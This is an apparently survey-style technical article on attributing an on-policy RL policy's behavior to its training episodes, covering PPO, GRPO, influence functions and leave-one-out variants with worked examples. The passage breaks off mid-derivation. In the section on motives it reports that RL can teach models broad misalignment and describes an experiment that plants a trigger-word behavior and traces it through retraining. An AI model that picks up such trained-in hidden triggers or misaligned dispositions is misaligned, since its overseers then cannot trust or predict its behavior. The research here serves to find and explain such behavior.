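# Attributing a policy's behavior to its own training episodes in on-policy reinforcement learning

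## Background: on-policy training and data attribution

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model attempts a task, a reward function scores the attempt, and an update to the model's parameters makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Researchers call the model a policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible action a probability, and they call one complete attempt an episode or a rollout. On-policy methods update the policy only on episodes it has just produced, then discard them. Language model developers use these methods to fit models to human preferences and, more recently, to train them on problems where a program can check the answer, an approach called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

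Data attribution aims to trace a trained model's behavior back to particular pieces of its training data. When the dataset is fixed, the standard measure of an example's influence is how the model changes when it is retrained without that example. This measure is harder to apply to on-policy training because an early episode changes the policy that generates later episodes, so removing it could change all the data the model sees afterwards.

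### Collecting and updating

An on-policy run alternates between collecting data and updating the policy, and one cycle of both is a round. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes this process. In round $k$, the policy, with parameters $\theta_k$, acts in its environment until it has filled a rollout buffer. The optimizer then takes gradient steps on small batches from that buffer to produce $\theta_{k+1}$, and the next round starts with an empty buffer. In game-playing and robot control, the buffer holds one record for each step of each episode. Each record contains the state, the action, the reward, the log-probability the policy gave the action, and two estimates of how well the policy was doing, the value and the advantage, which are explained below.

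For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token. An episode is usually one response to one prompt. Many implementations treat the whole response as a single action with a single reward, as Lambert (2025) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

### The policy gradient

Training aims to raise the expected reward

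$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_\theta}[R(\tau)],$$

where $\tau$ is an episode, $R(\tau)$ its total reward, and $p_\theta(\tau)$ the probability of that episode when the policy has parameters $\theta$. The awkward part is that $\theta$ appears only in the distribution. The reward may come from a unit test or a human rater, and neither has a derivative. The score-function identity gets round this. It is the chain rule for the logarithm, rearranged:

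$$\nabla_\theta p_\theta(\tau)=p_\theta(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(\tau),$$

and it follows that, for any quantity $f$ that does not itself depend on $\theta$,

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_\theta}[f(\tau)]=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_\theta}\big[f(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(\tau)\big].$$

The right-hand side is an average over episodes, so a program can estimate it by running the policy and averaging. The probability of an episode is a product of three kinds of factor: the chance of the starting state, the policy's probability for each action, and the environment's probability for each next state. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and only the action terms depend on $\theta$. What remains is the policy gradient:

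$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_\theta}\Big[\sum_t R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

The score, $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$, is the direction in parameter space that makes action $a_t$ more likely in state $s_t$. The reward determines how far a training update moves the parameters in that direction.

A second fact about the score does a lot of work in practice. Its average under the policy's own actions is zero, because probabilities always sum to one:

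$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)]=\sum_a\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

Subtracting from the reward any baseline that depends only on the state therefore leaves the expected gradient unchanged and can considerably reduce the noise in its estimate. If the baseline is the policy's average result from that state, the multiplier becomes the advantage $A$, an estimate of how much better an action was than the policy's average. Modern methods all use some version of the advantage.

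Subtracting a baseline matters for attribution because it makes an episode's raw reward a poor guide to how the episode changed the policy. An episode with reward 0.6 pushes the policy toward that episode's actions if the policy usually earns 0.2 in the same situation, and away from them if it usually earns 0.9.

### PPO

The policy gradient holds for episodes drawn from the very policy under update. After one gradient step the buffer is already slightly stale, yet throwing it away after a single step is wasteful. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted several passes over each buffer, and observed that doing this with the plain objective often led to "destructively large policy updates". Their method, PPO, starts from the ratio between the new and the old probability of an action,

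$$\rho_t=\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,\big/\,\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t),$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that collected the buffer, and maximizes

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_t\big[\min\big(\rho_tA_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)\big].$$

The clip function limits the ratio to between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon$ around 0.2. If the action was better than average, the objective rises with the ratio up to $1+\varepsilon$ and is flat beyond it. If the action was worse than average, the objective is flat below $1-\varepsilon$ and falls as the ratio rises above it. Taking the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms preserves the gradient when a better-than-average action has become less likely or a worse-than-average action more likely, so the update can still correct the change.

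Where the policy loss is flat for a record, that record contributes nothing to the gradient at that step, however large its advantage. A record can therefore stay in the buffer for a whole round but change the policy on only some of the passes.

Schulman and colleagues also gave a version that replaces clipping with a penalty:

$$L^{\text{KL}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_t\big[\rho_tA_t-\beta\,\text{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\big].$$

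KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for changing the policy. The adaptive variant halves $\beta$ when the policy has moved much less than a target amount and doubles it when the policy has moved much more. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82 and the best KL setting averaged 0.74. Training with neither safeguard did worse than a random policy, averaging −0.39.

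Clipping became the usual choice, but the KL-penalized form still appears in attribution research. One reason to prefer it is that the clipped objective has corners where second derivatives don't exist, and influence calculations often need them. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) assumes a twice-differentiable loss in its theory and uses KL-penalized PPO when comparing its estimates with retraining.

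### GRPO

PPO normally gets its advantages with the help of a value function, a second model that predicts future reward. For language models this second model is often about as large as the policy, and it has to judge half-written answers when the reward arrives only at the end. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), did away with it. GRPO samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt, scores them, and compares each with its siblings:

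$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Every token of response $i$ receives the same $A_i$, and the objective is otherwise the same as PPO's clipped objective. The original version also adds a KL penalty, but it penalizes distance from a frozen reference model, whereas PPO's KL penalty uses the policy that collected the current buffer. According to Lambert, many RLVR recipes now omit the reference penalty.

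Dividing by the standard deviation strongly affects how much credit each answer gets. Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and a fraction $p$ of the group is right. Each right answer then has advantage $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$. In a group of 64, the size used in the DeepSeekMath run, a lone right answer gets about 7.9, while each right answer in an evenly split group gets 1. If all 64 answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt in that round.

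A response's advantage therefore depends partly on the other responses to the same prompt. Deleting the only correct response in a group of 64 and recomputing changes the advantage of each of the 63 wrong responses from about −0.13 to zero.

Current practice is only approximately on-policy. The DeepSeekMath run made one update per round of sampling, but Lambert gives one to four gradient steps per batch as common. Large systems also generate text and train on separate machines, so the weights used to generate an episode may be older than the weights being updated. Even with identical weights, the generation and training software can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. Policy gradient theory assumes no such mismatches, and engineers correct for them by reweighting.

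### Attribution on a fixed dataset

The classical account of attribution comes from statistics, and Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought it to modern machine learning. They take a training set $z_1,\dots,z_n$ and a model whose parameters minimize the average loss:

$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_\theta\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^nL(z_i,\theta).$$

Let $\hat\theta$ be the parameters learned from the full training set, and $\hat\theta_{-z}$ the parameters that training would have produced without example $z$. The leave-one-out effect of $z$ is the change in some quantity of interest, called the target function, when $z$ is removed. When the target is the loss on a test example, the effect is $L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta_{-z})-L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)$. Computing this exactly for every training example requires one retraining per example, which is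 infeasible for a large dataset.

The influence function replaces removal with a tiny change of weight. Give $z$ an extra weight $\epsilon$ in the training loss and ask how fast the optimum moves. At $\hat\theta$ the gradients of all the training examples balance to zero. The extra weight upsets the balance by $\epsilon\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$, and the parameters shift by some $\Delta$ until the curvature of the loss restores it, which to first order means $H\Delta+\epsilon\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)=0$. Solving for $\Delta$ and applying the chain rule to the test loss gives

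$$\mathcal{I}(z,z_{\text{test}})=-\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta).$$

Taken one at a time, the symbols have fairly plain meanings:

- $\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$ is the pull of the training example on the parameters. It tends to be large for examples the model fits badly.
- $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. It measures how steeply that loss climbs as the parameters leave the optimum in each direction.
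- $H^{-1}$ turns a pull into a movement. The movement is large in flat directions, where, in Koh and Liang's picture, the other examples put up little "resistance".
- $\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)$ is the sensitivity of the target to each direction of movement.
- The minus sign is there because extra weight on $z$ moves the parameters downhill on $z$'s own loss.

Removing $z$ amounts to setting $\epsilon=-1/n$, so the estimated leave-one-out effect is $-\frac1n\mathcal{I}(z,z_{\text{test}})$.

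A one-parameter model shows how accurate the approximation can be. Suppose we fit a single number $\theta$ to 100 data points by least squares, so that $\hat\theta$ is their mean, which we take to be 5. With the loss $\frac12(\theta-z)^2$, the Hessian is 1. The formula predicts that removing a data point at 15 shifts the mean by −10/100, or −0.100, while the exact shift is −10/99, or about −0.101.

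Neural networks are a harder case, but Koh and Liang found the estimates useful there too. For logistic regression on handwritten digits, predicted and actual changes matched closely. They then trained a small convolutional network for 500,000 iterations. It had not converged, and they added a damping term to make its Hessian invertible. For the 100 most influential examples, the correlation between the predicted changes and those measured after retraining was 0.86.

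### What on-policy training breaks

The derivation assumes that the dataset stays fixed when one example's weight changes, that the loss stays the same throughout training, and that the parameters are at or near the minimum of that loss. On-policy training violates all three assumptions, though to different degrees.

The main problem for data attribution in on-policy training is that the dataset isn't fixed. Data affect the model, as in supervised learning, but the model also affects the data because each new policy generates the next buffer. Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, points out that the standard methods all assume that perturbing a training point leaves the future training data unchanged.

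Rege's example is a bandit, a simple task with two levers and no states. Suppose the policy starts out pulling lever 1 half of the time, pulls it in round one, and gets a reward of 1. With a step size of 0.5, his update rule raises the probability of lever 1 to about 73%. A learner without that update still has a probability of 50% in round two. This altered learner may well pull the other lever, and from then on the two runs learn from different experience. One can either keep round two as it happened or let the altered learner play it again, and the two options define different effects.

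Hu and colleagues regard the policy's effect on its later training data as the main obstacle to attribution. They warn that scores that leave it out would deviate significantly from the intended effect, with errors that may compound from round to round. Sampling is also random and has no derivative, so a gradient cannot pass through it directly. The score-function identity partly gets around this by using the derivative of the probability of drawing a token, rather than of the token itself. Liu and colleagues build on this identity and split an episode's influence into an optimization effect, which passes through later updates with the later data held fixed, and a sampling effect, which arises because the changed policy generates different later data. Their experiments suggest that the sampling effect may be small, at least over short stretches of training. Its size is probably the most important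 open disagreement in this literature, since nearly all methods that need little compute ignore it.

The loss also changes between rounds. PPO's ratio has the current round's starting policy in its denominator, and the advantages come from a value function that is still being trained. Removing a record from round 3 would therefore change the loss that round 4 applies, even to an identical step. The target function can change too, because expected return is an average over episodes from the policy being examined, not over a fixed test set. Hu and colleagues address this by freezing a reference policy and measuring a proxy for return on its episodes.

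PPO does not reach the optimum that the classical formula assumes. Each round takes a limited number of steps on its buffer, and clipping exists to keep the policy from fully minimizing that buffer's loss. Ordinary deep learning also stops short of an optimum, and Koh and Liang's result for an unconverged network suggests that the formula can still work in that case, although their network had only 2,616 parameters. A more basic problem is that the final round's loss contains no term for an episode from round 3, so the formula has nothing to reweight at the end of training. Some later methods don't need an optimum, including TracIn, which adds up gradient similarities along the training run, but they still treat the later data as fixed.

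### Why people want these attributions, and what counts as evidence

The most practical motive is debugging. In one test, Koh and Liang removed most of the children from the training data of a model that predicted hospital readmissions, which caused the model to make errors on children. The cause was not obvious from the learned weights, but each of the four remaining children had an influence score 30 to 40 times as large as that of the next most influential patient. In *Which Experiences Are Influential for RL Agents?*, Hiraoka, Wang and colleagues (2024) seek to identify which of the stored experiences an agent learns from harm its performance, without leave-one-out retraining, which usually takes too much computation. Another motive is choosing data. Reinforcement learning can take millions of interactions of very uneven quality, and identifying the harmful ones early would save a lot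 of computation. The motive closest to AI safety is explaining an unwanted disposition. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) observes that reinforcement learning can teach a language model unintended behaviors, including broad misalignment from rewards that look harmless. A developer who finds such a behavior would want to know which episodes taught it, but Nautiyal notes that researchers have tested the standard tools mostly on static datasets.

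Several kinds of evidence bear on whether a policy's behavior can be attributed to its own training episodes, and they support different claims. Theoretical work, such as Rege's, establishes what researchers could learn from a run's logs even in principle. Measurements on a single run, such as the gradient scores of Hu and colleagues, take little compute and cover every record, but researchers cannot tell from that run alone whether they are right. In filtering trials, researchers drop the low-scoring data and check whether training goes better. A gain shows that the scores are useful for selecting data, which is a weaker claim than that any particular score equals a leave-one-out effect.

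The most direct evidence comes from redoing the training. Fixed-log replay keeps the later recorded data unchanged, and *Non-Local Data Attribution for On-policy Reinforcement Learning* defines its leave-one-out objective this way. Resampled retraining lets the altered policy generate new data, as Liu and colleagues do over two rounds. In one clear example, Nautiyal rewarded a model for answering a nonsense trigger word with another nonsense word, then retrained it without the specially rewarded episodes. The behavior's frequency fell by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points across three random seeds, and did not change for any seed when he instead removed the same number of other episodes at random.

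## What removing one episode could mean

A leave-one-out effect compares the actual training run with a hypothetical run without one episode. In on-policy training, the removed episode helped shape the later data, so the effect has no definite value until a researcher specifies what the hypothetical run keeps from the original. Reasonable choices can give answers that differ by more than a factor of two.

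### A run with two rounds

A very small training run shows this. The policy takes action 1 with probability $\sigma(\theta)=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ and action 0 otherwise. Action 1 earns a reward of 1 and action 0 earns nothing. Each round consists of one action, the step size is 1, and there is no baseline, so $\theta$ moves by the reward times the score. Action 1 therefore raises $\theta$ by its score, $1-\sigma(\theta)$, and action 0 leaves $\theta$ unchanged.

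To choose an action, the program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and takes action 1 if the number is below $\sigma(\theta)$. Training starts at $\theta=0$, where $\sigma(\theta)=0.5$. In round 1 the draw gives action 1, and $\theta$ moves to $0+(1-0.5)=0.5$. In round 2, $\sigma(0.5)=0.622$ and the draw is 0.55, which gives action 1 again, and $\theta$ rises by $1-0.622=0.378$ to 0.878. The target function is the final $\theta$, and the question is how much of it depends on round 1.

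Larger runs have the same structure. In round $t$,

$$D_t=S(\theta_t,\xi_t),\qquad \theta_{t+1}=U(\theta_t,D_t),$$

where $\xi_t$ stands for the round's random numbers, $S$ turns the policy and those numbers into data, and $U$ is the update. Deleting an episode changes the parameters that enter the next round. From there the researcher can keep the later data $D_t$, keep only the random numbers $\xi_t$, or draw new random numbers. With a fixed dataset, $S$ doesn't depend on $\theta$, so keeping the random numbers also keeps the data.

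Together with some variations on deletion itself, this gives six versions of the effect:

| Version | What the researcher does | Change in final θ | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-log replay | Trains the altered policy on the recorded round 2 | −0.378 | How much did the episode add, given the data that followed? |
| Resampled retraining | Lets the altered policy generate a new round 2 | −0.378 or −0.878, with equal chance | What might this run have become without the episode? |
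| Expected effect | Generates round 2 many times with and without the episode's update, and compares the averages | −0.485 | How much does learning from the episode matter on average? |
| Coupled seeds | Lets the altered policy generate round 2 from the original random draw | −0.878 | What would this run have become with the same luck? |
| Infinitesimal down-weighting | Reduces the episode's weight by a tiny amount and scales up the result | −0.382 with later data fixed, −0.471 in expectation | How sensitive is the result to the episode's weight? |
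| Reward removal | Keeps the episode but sets its reward to 0 | Same as deletion here, but not in general | Did the reward matter, or the experience as a whole? |

### Keeping the later data

Under fixed-log replay, $\theta$ is still 0 when round 2 begins. The log contains action 1 with reward 1, so $\theta$ moves to $0+(1-0.5)=0.5$. The original run ended at 0.878, so the change is −0.378.

Round 1 moved $\theta$ by 0.5 when it happened, so about a quarter of its effect has gone by the end of the run. The effect shrinks because round 2 reinforces the same action. In the altered run, the policy enters round 2 taking action 1 half the time, so it learns more from a success than a policy that already takes it 62% of the time, and it partly catches up. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) describe the same pattern in supervised learning in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*.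 They delete an example from one training step and leave the rest of the sequence unchanged. In their illustration, an early text about quantum computing has less influence on the final model if similar texts come later.

Their trajectory-specific leave-one-out effect is the supervised-learning precursor of fixed-log replay. *Non-Local Data Attribution for On-policy Reinforcement Learning* calls the on-policy counterpart replay-LOO, which measures only the optimization effect.

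Even with fixed-log replay, researchers must choose the denominator of PPO's ratio. A PPO record stores the probability that the original policy gave the action, which was 0.622 in round 2. If the altered run keeps that number as the denominator, the ratio starts at $0.5/0.622=0.803$, which shrinks the step to 0.402 and makes the change −0.476. Recomputing the denominator, as though the altered policy had collected the data, restores the change to −0.378. Researchers describing a replay experiment should state which denominator they used.

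Fixed-log replay needs no new episodes and, once the order of the minibatches is fixed, gives a single number. But on-policy training might never have produced the altered run. With a draw of 0.55, a policy at $\theta=0$ would have taken action 0, yet the replay trains it on a success with action 1. Over many rounds, the altered policy could be trained on data less and less like what it would generate itself.

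### Letting the altered policy act again

Liu and colleagues define their leave-one-out effect, RL-LOO, with the later sampling included:

$$\text{RL-LOO}(z)=f(\tilde\theta_T^{-z})-f(\theta_T).$$

Here $f$ is the target function, $\theta_T$ is the final parameters of the original run, and $\tilde\theta_T^{-z}$ is the final parameters when training continues without $z$ and the altered policy collects its own data. In the example, the altered policy takes action 1 with probability 0.5 in round 2. Its parameter ends at 0.5 or 0, depending on the action it takes, so the effect is −0.378 or −0.878. This makes RL-LOO a random variable, and one retraining run gives one sample of it.

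Averaging over many altered runs gives $0.25-0.878=-0.628$. This quantity is slightly odd because it compares an average with a single lucky run. After round 1, the original policy had a 62% chance of ending at 0.878 and a 38% chance of ending at 0.5, for an average of 0.735. It beat that average by 0.143 because of the draw in round 2, but the comparison includes that 0.143 in the effect of round 1.

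Rege avoids this by averaging on both sides of the comparison. He fixes everything up to and including the episode, then compares the expected outcome with and without its update. In the example this gives $0.25-0.735=-0.485$. This seems the most useful number for deciding whether to train on similar episodes in future, but it is a less satisfying explanation of why this particular run ended at 0.878. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) draws a similar distinction for training on a fixed dataset. The usual scores estimate the average result of new runs trained from scratch without an example, while retraining from a stored optimizer state in the same data order tests the effect in one run.

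An episode could also have an expected effect near zero because it made some runs much better and others much worse. For a safety investigation, the runs that got worse might be the ones that matter. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats the outcome of training as a distribution over runs and identifies training examples that change this distribution drastically without necessarily moving its mean.

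With coupled seeds, the rerun without round 1 uses the same random draws as the original run, but the data it collects can change. The draw in round 2 is still 0.55, but the threshold is now 0.5 instead of 0.622, so the policy takes action 0, earns no reward, and its parameter stays at 0. The change is −0.878, which is everything the original run learned, because removing round 1 also removes the success in round 2.

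That is the answer for one seed. Averaged over many round-2 draws, the paired comparison again gives −0.485, because each policy still sees its own correct distribution of draws. Sharing draws lowers the standard deviation of the difference from about 0.31 to about 0.16, so the same precision takes about a quarter as many pairs of runs. *CounterPlay* (2026) also uses shared draws when it retries one driving situation in several driving styles, because with independent draws the outcomes could differ by chance as well as by style. In longer runs, sharing draws may reduce the noise less, because the two policies reach different states and the same random number can have a different effect in each.

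Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *Who Taught the Robot That?*, measured the distance between fixed-log replay and a full rerun in simulation. Several scripted users took turns correcting a robot policy, which learned by imitating their corrections. To remove one user, Pathak and Krishna reran the whole deployment without that user, kept the same random numbers for the remaining sessions, and compared the result with a replay of those sessions from the original log. When users took over control completely, the distance was within training noise, at 0.91 times the noise level on a two-dimensional delivery task and 0.90 times on a simulated arm. When users only nudged the robot's action 30% of the way towards their preference, the distances were 1.50 and 1.69 times the noise level.

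The nudged corrections consisted mostly of the robot's own action, which the removed user had influenced. The removed user had also changed which situations the other users saw and corrected. Both problems seem likely to be at least as serious in on-policy reinforcement learning, where the policy chooses every logged action. The comparison is loose, though, because such a policy learns from rewards rather than from people's corrections. The effects in these experiments were also small relative to the noise.

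The choice of version can reverse the sign of an effect. Rege proves this with a two-lever bandit. In round 1 the learner pulls lever 1 and gets a reward, which brings its probability of pulling lever 1 to 50%. Suppose lever 1 always gives a reward, lever 0 gives one 95% of the time, and the second-round step size is 1.5. By his formulas, a little extra weight on round 1 lowers the final probability of pulling lever 1 at a rate of 0.017 per unit of weight under average fixed-log replay, but raises it by 0.225 per unit when the learner acts again.

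The reversal comes from his update rule, which divides the reward by the probability of the lever pulled. Extra weight on round 1 makes lever 1 more probable, so a recorded pull of lever 1 in round 2 produces a smaller update and a recorded pull of lever 0 a larger one. Either change lowers the final probability of lever 1 by more than the extra weight in round 1 raises it. A learner that acts again is also more likely to pull lever 1, and one rewarded pull takes that lever's probability from 50% to about 95%. The result depends on large steps. Rege also shows that, for policies whose probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, the gap between the two effects shrinks with the square of the learning rate.

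### Turning down the weight, or removing the reward

Influence functions replace deletion with a small change of weight, and on-policy methods can do the same. Give round 1 a weight $w$, so that its update becomes $0.5w$. With round 2 fixed, the final parameter is

$$0.5w+1-\sigma(0.5w).$$

At $w=1$ its derivative is 0.382. Extrapolating to $w=0$ predicts a change of −0.382, close to the −0.378 from actual replay. For the expected outcome, the same calculation predicts a change of −0.471, and the actual change is −0.485.

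The approximation fails with coupled seeds. A tiny reduction in weight leaves $\sigma(\theta)$ well above the draw of 0.55, so the policy takes the same action in round 2 and the derivative is again 0.382. The action flips only when the weight falls below about 0.4, and then the result jumps. For a policy with discrete actions, a derivative taken along one run with fixed draws misses the sampling effect. The derivative of an average includes this effect, and Liu and colleagues estimate it with a first-order method, RL-IF.

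Giving an episode zero weight also differs slightly from the episode never having happened. In Rege's formulation, the learner observes the episode but does not update on it, so the episode stays in the history. This makes no difference in the two-round example, but it would matter in a system that chose the next prompt based on past success rates, because the removed success would still count toward those rates.

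Removing only an episode's reward answers a narrower question than deleting the episode. In the two-round example both have the same effect, because an action with no reward causes no update. With a baseline of 0.5, the effects differ. The original success now has advantage 0.5 and moves $\theta$ to 0.25. Deleting the episode leaves $\theta$ at 0, whereas setting its reward to 0 gives an advantage of −0.5 and moves $\theta$ to −0.25, so the missing reward counts as evidence against the action. *D'BEAST* (Irfan, Khatim and Arief, 2026) applies this distinction to a simulated driving agent, comparing a replay that skips the agent's bad experiences with one that removes only their penalties.

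### Deleting a response from a GRPO group

GRPO adds a complication even before we consider later data. Suppose a group of four responses has rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the successful response has an advantage of $0.75/0.433=1.73$ and each failed response has an advantage of $-0.25/0.433=-0.58$.

Suppose also that the responses come from the two-action policy at $\theta=0$, where the score is 0.5 for action 1 and −0.5 for action 0. The success contributes $1.73\times0.5=0.87$ to the summed gradient. The three failures together contribute the same amount, $3\times(-0.58)\times(-0.5)=0.87$. Their contribution is positive because lowering the probability of action 0 raises that of action 1. The update is the average over the four responses, 0.433.

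If a researcher drops only the successful episode's gradient term, the failures still push the policy towards action 1, and the update is 0.217, half its original size. If the researcher instead deletes the episode and recomputes the advantages, the remaining rewards are all 0, so every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update.

Gradient-based scores generally treat the advantages as fixed, so they estimate the effect of dropping the episode's term. A retraining test that recomputes the advantages also includes the effect of changing them, so the scores may match its results poorly even if they accurately estimate the effect of dropping the term alone.

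A milder form of this problem exists in PPO, which usually estimates a step's advantage from the prediction errors at that step and later ones. Deleting a record after the advantages are computed removes its gradient term, but its reward still counts in the advantages of earlier steps in the same episode. The effect of a deletion also depends on the divisor. Liu and colleagues keep dividing by the original batch size, so the update loses one term and the other records gain no extra weight.

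### Record, episode or batch

Rege separates three decisions behind any attribution claim: which unit is removed, what happens to later data, and which target function is used. Papers that all use the word "influence" may measure different things even when they agree on two of these decisions.

The unit of attribution can be as small as one occurrence of a record in one minibatch, which is what Liu and colleagues use. Their PPO settings for a simulated four-legged robot make 20 passes over each buffer, so deleting one occurrence leaves the same record in the other 19. Hu and colleagues sum a record's scores over every pass in the round, which is closer to removing the record. When a developer asks which response led a language model to learn a bad habit, the natural unit is the episode, or a set of similar episodes, with the advantages recomputed, rather than either of these.

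An episode's timing is also part of the unit being removed. The same response updates a different policy in round 3 than in round 300, and different data follow it. Wang and colleagues estimated influence throughout the training of Pythia-410M, a small language model, and found a very brief period of high influence at the start, a long period of low influence, and a gradual rise towards the end. The model was trained on a fixed corpus, so this result does not measure the sampling effect, but it shows why a score based on content alone would be incomplete.

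Larger units are easier to test, because removing one record changes the final policy very little compared with the noise from resampling. In their main test against retraining, Liu and colleagues removed 4,096 records at a time and compared the result with the sum of those records' individual scores. The comparison assumes that the records' effects roughly add up, and there are good reasons why they might not.

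In the two-round example, deleting round 2 alone leaves $\theta$ at 0.5, a change of −0.378. Under fixed-log replay, deleting round 1 alone also gives −0.378. The two effects sum to −0.755, which falls short of the −0.878 from deleting both rounds because each success partly makes up for the loss of the other. With coupled seeds, deleting round 1 alone already gives −0.878, so the sum is −1.255. This overshoots because it counts the round 2 success twice, once in its own right and once as a consequence of round 1.

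Pathak and Krishna compared the two approaches by ranking six users by their influence on the robot. They either removed each user's sessions one at a time and added up the changes, or removed all of the user's sessions together. The summed changes had a mean rank correlation with the ranking from full reruns of 0.19 when users took over control and 0.31 when they nudged. Removing all of a user's sessions together gave 0.25 and 0.32. The differences are small and the rankings from full reruns were noisy, so this is weak evidence about how badly additivity fails. The results do suggest that removing sessions one at a time was no more accurate, and it took 1.7 times as much compute.

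Redundancy within a GRPO group can have a much larger effect. For the same two-action policy at $\theta=0$, rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 give advantages of 1, 1, −1 and −1 and an average update of 0.5. Deleting either success, recomputing the advantages and averaging over the three remaining responses gives an update of 0.471, a change of only −0.029. A ranking of single effects would therefore put each success near the bottom, even though deleting both reduces the update to zero. A developer who suspects that many similar episodes caused a behavior should remove them together, as Nautiyal did with the specially rewarded episodes in his trigger-word experiment.

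## Following an episode's effect through later updates and later sampling

Retraining once per episode usually takes too much compute, so researchers try to use the original run alone to estimate the effect of removing an episode. Their technique, called unrolled differentiation, treats the removal as a small shift in the parameters and calculates how each later training step changes that shift. With a fixed dataset, the calculation only has to carry the shift through each update. In on-policy training, the shift also changes the data the policy collects, so the calculation needs an extra term.

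### A fixed sequence of steps

Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019), in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, worked out the fixed-data case. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves the parameters against the average loss gradient of a small batch $D_t$:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\frac{\eta_t}{b}\sum_{x\in D_t}\nabla\ell(\theta_t,x),$$

where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate and $b$ the batch size. Suppose we remove example $z$ from step $k$ and keep everything else. Let $\delta_t$ be the altered parameters minus the original ones. Right after step $k$, the altered run lacks only $z$'s share of the step:

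$$\delta_{k+1}=\frac{\eta_k}{b}\nabla\ell(\theta_k,z).$$

At the next step both runs use the same batch, but they compute its gradient at slightly different points. To first order the two gradients differ by $H_t\delta_t$, where $H_t$ is the Hessian of the batch's average loss, and so

$$\delta_{t+1}\approx(I-\eta_tH_t)\,\delta_t.$$

Applying this rule up to the last step and then taking the inner product with the gradient of the target function $f$ gives the estimate

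$$f(\theta_T')-f(\theta_T)\approx\nabla f(\theta_T)^\top\,(I-\eta_{T-1}H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta_{k+1}H_{k+1})\,\frac{\eta_k}{b}\nabla\ell(\theta_k,z).$$

Each factor in the product shrinks the shift where the loss curves upwards, because the gradient draws both runs towards the same low point, and enlarges it where the loss curves downwards. Policy-gradient losses often curve downwards because a negative advantage flips the sign of a record's loss, so later failures can magnify an early episode's effect. Suppose a two-action policy picks one action with probability 0.622, and the loss is minus the advantage times the log-probability of the action taken. A step of size 1 then multiplies an earlier shift by 0.765 on a record with advantage 1, and by 1.235 on a record with advantage −1.

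The formula does not require the model to reach an optimum. It also shows where the inverse Hessian in the classical influence function comes from. If training used the same example at every step near an optimum, and the Hessian stayed roughly constant, the example's contributions would form the series $\eta\,(I+(I-\eta H)+(I-\eta H)^2+\dots)$, which sums to $H^{-1}$. An on-policy episode contributes to only one round, so its contributions do not add up to $H^{-1}$.

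Hara and colleagues compared their estimates with the results of retraining on 200 examples at a time. For tiny neural networks, the rank agreement (Kendall's tau, where 1 means the same order) ranged from 0.45 to 0.75 on three datasets, compared with 0.27 to 0.54 for the classical formula. For logistic regression, it was 0.93 or higher. Their theory follows the same pattern, since the error stays bounded for strongly convex losses however long training lasts, but for other losses their bound grows exponentially in $\sqrt T$, even when the learning rate shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$. Wang and colleagues later proved a bound that does not grow with $T$ at similar learning rates, although their proof uses a simplified model of training.

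### Letting the shift change the data

Liu and colleagues extend this calculation to on-policy training. In their notation, round $t$ starts with parameters $\theta_t^{(0)}$, which collect the buffer, and then takes $M$ gradient steps. The average update depends on parameters in two places:

$$F(\vartheta,\beta)=\vartheta-\eta_t\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_t(\cdot\mid\beta)}\big[\nabla\ell(\vartheta,x)\big].$$

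Here $\vartheta$ is the parameters under update, and $\beta$ is the parameters of the policy that collected the data. The derivative with respect to $\vartheta$ is the factor $I-\eta_tH_t$ again. The score-function identity gives the derivative with respect to $\beta$ as an average of gradients times scores. Liu and colleagues then replace both averages with sums over the recorded minibatch. If $\delta_0$ is the shift at the start of the round and $\delta_j$ the shift after its step $j$, the result is

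$$\delta_j=A_j\,\delta_{j-1}+B_j\,\delta_0,$$

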